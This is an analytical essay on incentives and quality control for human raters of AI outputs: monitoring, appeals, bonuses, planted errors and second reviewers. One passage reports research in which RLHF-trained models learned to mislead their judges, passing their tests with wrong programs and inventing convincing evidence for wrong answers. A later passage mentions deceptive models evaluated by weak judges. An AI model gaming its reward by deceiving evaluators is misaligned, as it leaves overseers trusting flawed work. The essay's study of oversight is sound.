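The software also has to record behavior that changes when a rater takes care. Someone reading a long answer closely may not touch the keyboard for six minutes, and a program that monitors typing would record her as idle. Records of whether she opened a cited source or scrolled to the end of a document would be more useful, though a determined cheat can fake those too.

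Two of Dzieza's interviewees evaded the software. Chris, a television writer, switched it off while he read the instructions, and again when he ran over the time limit, to finish the task unpaid. A retail expert had to write requests that a model would fail at. After her time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched the software off and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make them fail. Chris worked harder than his record showed, while the retail expert worked less, and both left the company with false data about how long the task takes.

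Those data matter if managers use them to set the next limit. Suppose a task takes five hours, but half of the raters report only three. The recorded average is then four hours. If that becomes the limit, raters who reported honestly must now hide an hour or rush. *It’s Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of how workers understand and resist surveillance, describes a similar effect in jobs where managers compare each worker's pace with the average. Workers sacrifice quality and safety to improve their times, which raises the pace expected of everyone.

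These stories suggest that evasion is most tempting when raters can't meet the target honestly, as the retail expert no longer could. The stories don't show that monitoring lowers effort overall, because many raters may work more steadily when monitored, and journalists are less likely to hear from them.

How managers use the records also matters. In Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, workers who received monitoring data as coaching could judge it in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense. When managers used the same kind of data directly in performance evaluations, the context was often lost and the results seemed arbitrary. A requester could ask raters what happened when they take longer than expected, and dismiss them only for failures on the work itself.

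In 2024, Google Help workers at the contractor Accenture, who are colleagues of some raters, won a union contract that bans keystroke and mouse monitoring. It also guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay. Notice creates the last-week problem described earlier, but a requester can reduce it by making the severance conditional on careful work to the end. Because the union can contest a false accusation of carelessness, workers have more reason to trust that they will be paid than if the company alone controlled the payment.

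### What a right to appeal does

Suppose a monthly check removes 40% of careless raters and, by mistake, 5% of careful ones. Over a year, about 46% of the careful raters would lose their jobs. The requester then introduces appeals, which reinstate four in five of the careful raters who were dismissed and one in ten of the careless ones. Now 36% of careless raters and 1% of careful ones are dismissed each month. Skimming still adds 35 percentage points to the monthly risk of dismissal, but only about 11% of careful raters lose their jobs over the year. Because a careful rater can expect to stay longer, she also has more to lose by skimming.

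This depends on appeals distinguishing the two groups better than the original check did. If reviewers reinstated everyone who complained, the threat of dismissal would disappear.

Raters say that appeals barely work. Of the survey respondents who had been suspended, 88% weren't paid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months after what looked like an automated flag, and got back in only because a friendly manager intervened. Another, an expert in business, said that someone without that expertise had marked down a response. Managers often told people to raise their average with more good work instead of examining their appeals.

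Platforms say they keep the reasons for suspensions secret to avoid helping scammers, according to Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk. The concern is legitimate when an explanation would reveal a hidden test question or a sign of AI use. But a requester can often show a rater the answer it objected to without revealing how it identified that answer. It could then give the item to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision. Reviewing the case of a rater with months of training costs much less than finding a replacement.

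## Rating tasks that are hard or take hours

A rater who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, 5% of them gold questions, gives the requester 50 test results a week. If she instead writes ten four-hour reviews a week, the same 5% produces one result every two weeks, and collecting 50 would take almost two years.

Suppose the rater's work usually passes 90% of checks. Even if the requester checks all ten of her reviews each week, luck will typically move her weekly pass rate about 9 percentage points up or down. The requester needs about 28 results to distinguish raters like her from those who pass only 70% of checks, if it wants to accept at least 80% of the good raters and at most 5% of the bad ones. Collecting that many results takes just over half a week with comparisons. With long reviews, it takes nearly three weeks if the requester checks every one, and over a year if it checks 5%.

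Long reviews seldom come with an answer key, so checking one may require another expert to redo the work. Checking fewer reviews saves money, but the bonus for passing a check then has to be much larger. Suppose a rater earns $400 per review and values her time at $50 an hour. A careful review takes her four hours, but she could write a plausible one in one hour, so being careful takes an extra $150 worth of her time. If care raises her chance of passing a check by 20 percentage points, the bonus that makes it worth her time is at least $750 when the requester checks every review, and $15,000 when it checks one in twenty.

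### When skill runs out before effort

Some hard reviews require knowledge that a bonus can't give a rater. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by METR, which tests what AI systems can do, includes a small example. Outside contractors and the maintainers of a codebase both graded solutions to real problems in it. The maintainers' grades correlated with each other at 88–91%, and the contractors' at only 50–60%.

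The contractors took eight minutes per solution on average and the maintainers three and a half, so the contractors weren't rushing. When contractors tried to solve the problems themselves, they often didn't know the tools the code relied on and took 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer. The comparison covers only a handful of problems, but a requester that measured effort by time would have rewarded the contractors, who were the less reliable graders.

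A second estimate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People judged which of two answers about a story was right without access to the story. They saw either a debate between two AI models that had read it or the advice of a single model, which might be arguing for the wrong answer. Judges chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of single-adviser sessions. The researchers then reviewed all 161 mistakes to find the causes.

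Inattention contributed to 25% of the wrong judgements in debates and 11% of those in single-adviser sessions. Perfect attention would therefore have prevented at most about 3 mistakes per 100 debates and 2 or 3 per 100 sessions. Judges in the single-adviser sessions usually went wrong because they couldn't get the model to reveal the evidence against its answer. The researchers had selected judges for their agreement with others and the quality of their explanations, so inattention would probably matter more among ordinary raters.

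### What researchers have paid for hard judgements

Several research projects have hired people for this kind of work and described how they paid them. None had the same work done both with and without the bonus, so the effect of their incentives is untested.

The most carefully designed scheme is in *QuALITY* (2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Freelance writers, many of them teachers, earned $12.50 for writing ten questions about a text, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions: most checkers agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question clear and answerable, and most people given only 45 seconds to search the text got it wrong. Writers earned the bonus on about four questions in ten and made roughly $21 an hour.

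A requester could pay on similar terms for gold questions that careful readers get right and skimmers get wrong.

The checkers were Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test, which 45 of 148 did. They answered 20 questions about a text in an estimated 45 to 55 minutes and earned a 50-cent bonus for each answer that matched the consensus of the other checkers and the writer. Individual checkers agreed with the final answer key 91% of the time, although their votes helped decide it. When a checker disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of a text's questions, the researchers had the text done again. They also removed 11 people for low accuracy. Screening, the bonus and the threat of removal could each explain the good results.

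Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave their judges a score instead of a bonus. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people from New York University, most of them student debaters, judged arguments about stories they hadn't read. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who is 80% sure expects to score −0.72 before the penalty, and one who is 90% sure expects −0.47. Another round that would take her from 80% to 90% is therefore worth 0.25 points and costs 0.05.

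The researchers paid judges by the hour whatever their scores, so a judge's score determined only her place on a leaderboard. Judges were right in 84% of debates between two people and 74% of sessions with a single adviser. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing their minds. The experiment tested the value of debate and did not measure the leaderboard's effect.

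An earlier study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), paid the people who wrote the arguments $18 per text plus a bonus. When they defended the right answer, they got 20 cents for each judge who chose it. When they defended a wrong answer, they got 75 cents for each judge who chose it or gave up. Most spent about an hour on each text and earned just over $20. Paying people to persuade suits an experiment that needs convincing arguments for wrong answers, but it would be a dangerous way to pay someone who reports errors to a developer.

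#### Paid attempts at long software tasks

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt the tasks it uses to test AI systems, so it can measure how long people take. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a job advertisement, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Contractors on one set of tasks earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Of about 460 attempts, 286 were successful and usable.

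METR concluded that this scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, because they could expect to earn more on another task. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who wrote one of the tasks distrusts the human timings for similar reasons. The incentive seems to have backfired on long tasks, although the evidence is METR's interpretation and not an experiment. A reviewer who earns a bonus for each success could similarly abandon the difficult reports, which may be the ones the developer most needs her to read.

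On another set of tasks, METR gave contractors a fixed eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. According to its *AI R D Evaluation Report*, 82% of 71 attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat strong reference solutions. A fixed period gives people less reason to guess and move on. But the tasks and the measure of success were different, so the results can't show which arrangement works better.

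#### Experts who grade professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of professionals on tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations. Experts from 44 occupations graded the results without being told who had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, grading one model took about 2,000 hours, which would cost $200,000 at $100 an hour. The researchers say only that experts were "well compensated". They required an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and asked graders to justify their choices in detail.

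Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If a grader who chooses at random agrees with an expert half the time, the requester needs about 35 comparisons to distinguish her from a careful grader. A grader who takes care on half the items and guesses on the rest would agree 60.5% of the time. Detecting her would require about 130 comparisons, which would take a second expert more than three weeks.

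Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A human grader who copied its answers would look almost as careful as a real expert, and telling the two apart by agreement rate alone would take over 500 comparisons.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that studies measuring human performance for comparison with AI need to be more rigorous and transparent. Publishing the pay, the bonus rule and the number of people who gave up would help with both, since METR's results would be hard to interpret without these details.

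### Evaluators who run out of time

QuALITY also measures the effect of hurrying, which the surveys of raters' working conditions did not. The same pool of qualified workers answered its questions with and without a time limit. They got 48% right when they had 45 seconds to search the text, compared with 91% agreement with the answer key when they had no limit. Requesters should expect a smaller gap elsewhere, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that skimmers got wrong, and 45 seconds is extremely short.

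Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the more realistic case of a model trained on a reward that imitates human judgement. They hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each computer program. Both groups judged a small model's work from before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Arena. For programming, the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests of each program.

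Training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people approved, before and after | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

The readers were choosing between two answers, so an error rate of 59% is worse than flipping a coin.

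Effort doesn't seem to have fallen. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, and were harder to read. In the reading task, its arguments for wrong answers had fewer contradictions and included invented evidence that people found more convincing.

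Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students' pay also depended on how sure they said they were:

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| 75% sure | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A student with no idea of the answer would average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming to be 75% sure and $2 by admitting doubt. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers. They acknowledge that the rule isn't proper, so the stated confidence levels aren't reliable probabilities. The rule does reward care, because every 10 percentage points of accuracy are worth 80 cents to someone who claims certainty. Everyone in each task had the same bonus and time limit, so the experiment can't show whether more money or more time would have reduced the errors.

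These results come from two small models, but the same thing could happen in any training that relies on hurried ratings. If raters have time to check only a few things, a model can get a high reward by getting just those things right. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often.

Later research has tried to make weak judges harder to fool. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, small language models evaluated larger ones. As ordinary judges, they did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers then used a form of peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps the small model predict another model's answer:

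log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer)

This method still worked when the evaluated models were over 100 times larger. However, all the participants were AI models, and a rater's colleagues may all have believed the same convincing error. The result is encouraging for automatic evaluation but gives little guidance on how to pay a person who has only three minutes.

### Rare errors and tired eyes

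A careful reviewer spends most of her time reading things that are correct. Psychologists have studied lapses of attention in this kind of work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for rare jumps missed more of them after half an hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. Reviewing a document is closer to the radiologist's task, so a reviewer who loses concentration can go back, if she realises she needs to.

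Even when they can look for as long as they like, people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-rays of luggage. People missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, according to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets in laboratory searches where at most one display in ten contains one. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, the share of searches with a target is well below 1%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

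As models improve, serious errors in their work become rarer too, which would make a reviewer's job more like a baggage screener's. The type of error also matters. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and for anything from a broad category. They missed 5% of the particular objects and 37.5% of those from the broad category, which appeared less often. An instruction to report "anything unsafe" resembles the broad category, so a reviewer may do better with a list of specific faults, but she could then overlook faults that aren't on it.

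More effort only partly helps people catch rare errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to counter people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate this effect, and showing them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at did not reduce it. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets as wide as before. A minimum time per item or a screen recorder might therefore make raters more diligent without stopping them from missing rare errors more often than common ones.

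Money has some effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when targets had unequal rewards than when they had equal ones. But when the target with the highest reward was not the most frequent one, frequency influenced the search more than reward did.

### Planting errors

If people miss errors because the errors are rare, a requester can add some. Airports do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, she immediately learns it was fake. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. The planted weapons serve as gold questions and may also make screeners more alert to real weapons.

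In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched screens full of Ls for an occasional T. Some had 50 extra screens, all containing a T, mixed in with 250 ordinary ones. Others had a separate block of 50 extra screens, half of them with a T. Both groups got feedback on the extra screens, and both found more of the Ts on ordinary screens than they did without the extra ones.

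A second experiment added a rare O as another target. The more often the extra screens contained one letter, the more they helped people find that letter, but the benefit didn't spread much to the other. Planting wrong dates could therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong dates while doing little to help them find flawed reasoning. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from people believing the target was more common, not from the feedback alone.

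Planted targets can also cause false alarms. Wolfe's group inserted ten blocks of 40 searches, with targets in half the searches, among 1,000 searches where targets were rare. People then missed fewer rare targets but reported more targets that weren't there. Later studies with professional baggage screeners and with specialists who examine cervical smears found that this method also improved their ability to tell targets from harmless objects.

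Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a second reader at the same total workload. In one version, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, as at a breast screening service in Australia. In the other, one person searched each real image, along with enough planted targets (about seven for every ten real images) to raise the frequency of targets from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, people spent 22.8 seconds before reporting that nothing was there, up from 13.5. They seemed to find more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no clear gain in accuracy. Each experiment had only seven pairs of observers, and the images were artificial.

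Seven dummy reports for every ten real ones would be far too expensive, but a requester can plant several errors inside a real report. Suppose a report makes 100 claims that a reviewer can check, two of which are wrong, and the requester alters eight more. The share of wrong claims rises from 2% to 10%, and ten reports a week give the requester 80 test results instead of ten. If a careful reviewer finds 80% of planted errors, luck will typically move her weekly score by only about 4.5 percentage points. The actual variation will be somewhat larger, because a reviewer who skips a section misses every error in it.

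The bonuses become affordable as well. If a quick reviewer finds 30% of the planted errors, a careful one finds four more per report. The bonus for each error found has to be at least $37.50 to cover the $150 of extra effort, and at that rate a careful reviewer would earn an average of $240 in bonuses per report. The requester also has to deduct money for false alarms, or a reviewer could flag every claim.

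If an expert earns $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes to write each planted error, eight errors add $200 to the cost of a $400 review. Using software to write them would be cheaper, but its errors may not resemble the ones models make, and a chatbot may find them easily. Someone also has to restore the original claims before the report is used for training.

### Who checks the checker

A requester can also look for real errors by paying for more checking. The table compares four ways to do this for the same $400 review, where working carefully costs the rater an extra $150. The figures depend on assumptions explained below.

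| Method | Cost of checking | Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A second expert repeats every review | $516 per review | $714 per match |
| A second expert repeats one review in ten | $52 per review, on average | $7,140 per match |
| A checker repeats ten of the review's 100 steps | $40 per review | $30 per step that passes |
| A bounty for real errors | $25 per claimed error | $3,000 per confirmed error |

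#### A second expert

The first two rows assume that each review ends in a verdict, such as which of two reports is better. They also assume that two careful experts agree 71% of the time, as in GDPval, and that a careless expert agrees with a careful one half the time. Whenever the first two experts disagree, a third reviews the work and is also paid $400. This adds $116 on average if the requester has every review repeated.

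The third expert settles disagreements but won't notice an error that both of the others missed. Such errors may be common. Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. If each expert misses one error in five and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4% of errors. If the second expert instead misses half of the errors the first missed, together they miss 10%.

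Double review can also make both people less careful. If each relies on the other and misses 40% of errors instead of 20%, together they will miss 16% even if their mistakes are independent. The requester would then pay two people for a result little better than one careful expert's. Showing the second expert the first one's verdict makes it easier for her to rely on him, since she can approve it without reading the report. In the face-labelling study, Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried passing work from one person to the next for improvement, and it didn't raise quality.

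Each task in GDPval went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. Experts left detailed comments, and the task was revised before the next review. This much review seems worth the money for a test that developers will use repeatedly, but not for an answer that a model will see once in training.

#### Repeating a random sample

Repeating one review in ten costs far less, and a rater who doesn't know which of her reviews will be repeated has to take care on all of them. But a careful rater will disagree with a careful checker 29% of the time, so one mismatch is very weak evidence of carelessness. The $7,140 bonus is also unrealistic. The requester can use the repeated reviews to decide which raters to keep, if it waits for enough results and gives raters a reason to value future work.

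One way to check the checkers is to occasionally send the same review to two of them without telling either. How often they agree also shows how much disagreement to expect from careful people. QuALITY repeated work that differed too often from the question writers' answers. This targeted check catches problems sooner than random sampling, but it can't catch someone who agrees for the wrong reasons.

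#### Splitting the work into steps

A long review is hard to test because it produces only one verdict after hours of work. If the reviewer has to record a source for each of 100 claims, a checker can pick ten at random and see whether the sources support them. If a full review takes four hours, checking ten claims takes about 24 minutes and costs $40. If taking care leads to five more of the ten claims passing, paying the reviewer $30 for each pass is enough to make care worthwhile. Asking the reviewer only whether each claim is correct would be much less informative, because someone who marked all 100 as correct would usually be right.

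Short steps also make it easier to monitor the checker. Each check takes only minutes, so the requester can give her gold questions or send some steps to several people. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier system for marking objects in pictures, in which one worker drew a box around an object, another checked the box and a third looked for objects that were still unmarked. It correctly covered 97.9% of images, though those images contained few objects. Looking for omissions matters for reviews too, because checking the steps a rater recorded won't reveal the ones she left out.

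Some faults are visible only when the work is judged as a whole. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the changes written by recent AI agents that passed automated tests. A report can also have a sound source for every claim and still reach a foolish conclusion. Raters who earn bonuses only for individual steps have little reason to look for such faults, so an expert still needs to read some reports from beginning to end.

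#### Bounties for errors

A bounty pays the rater for each real error she finds. Confirming an error is usually quicker than finding it, and the table includes 15 minutes at $100 an hour for confirming each one. For every problem in METR's software study, grading a solution was faster than producing one.

Bounties for finding errors work less well when most reports are good, because even careful reviewers rarely find anything. Suppose one report in ten contains a serious error, which careful reviewers find 80% of the time and hasty ones 30%. Care then raises the chance of earning the bounty by only five percentage points per report, so the bounty must be at least $3,000 to make up for $150 of extra work. Careful reviewers would earn no bounty on most reports, and the requester couldn't tell them from people who hadn't looked. If half of the reports contained an error, $600 would be enough,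 so bounties are better suited to early models or to work that other checks have already flagged.

A $3,000 bounty also tempts raters to make false claims. If the checker accepts one dubious claim in 20, each is worth $150 on average, which is as much as the extra effort of a careful review is worth. The requester could charge a fee for rejected claims or limit how many each rater can submit. It could also pay a second expert to defend the report, since judges in the debate study did better when they heard both sides. Those judges were still wrong in 16% of debates, so a large disputed bounty would need more than one judge.
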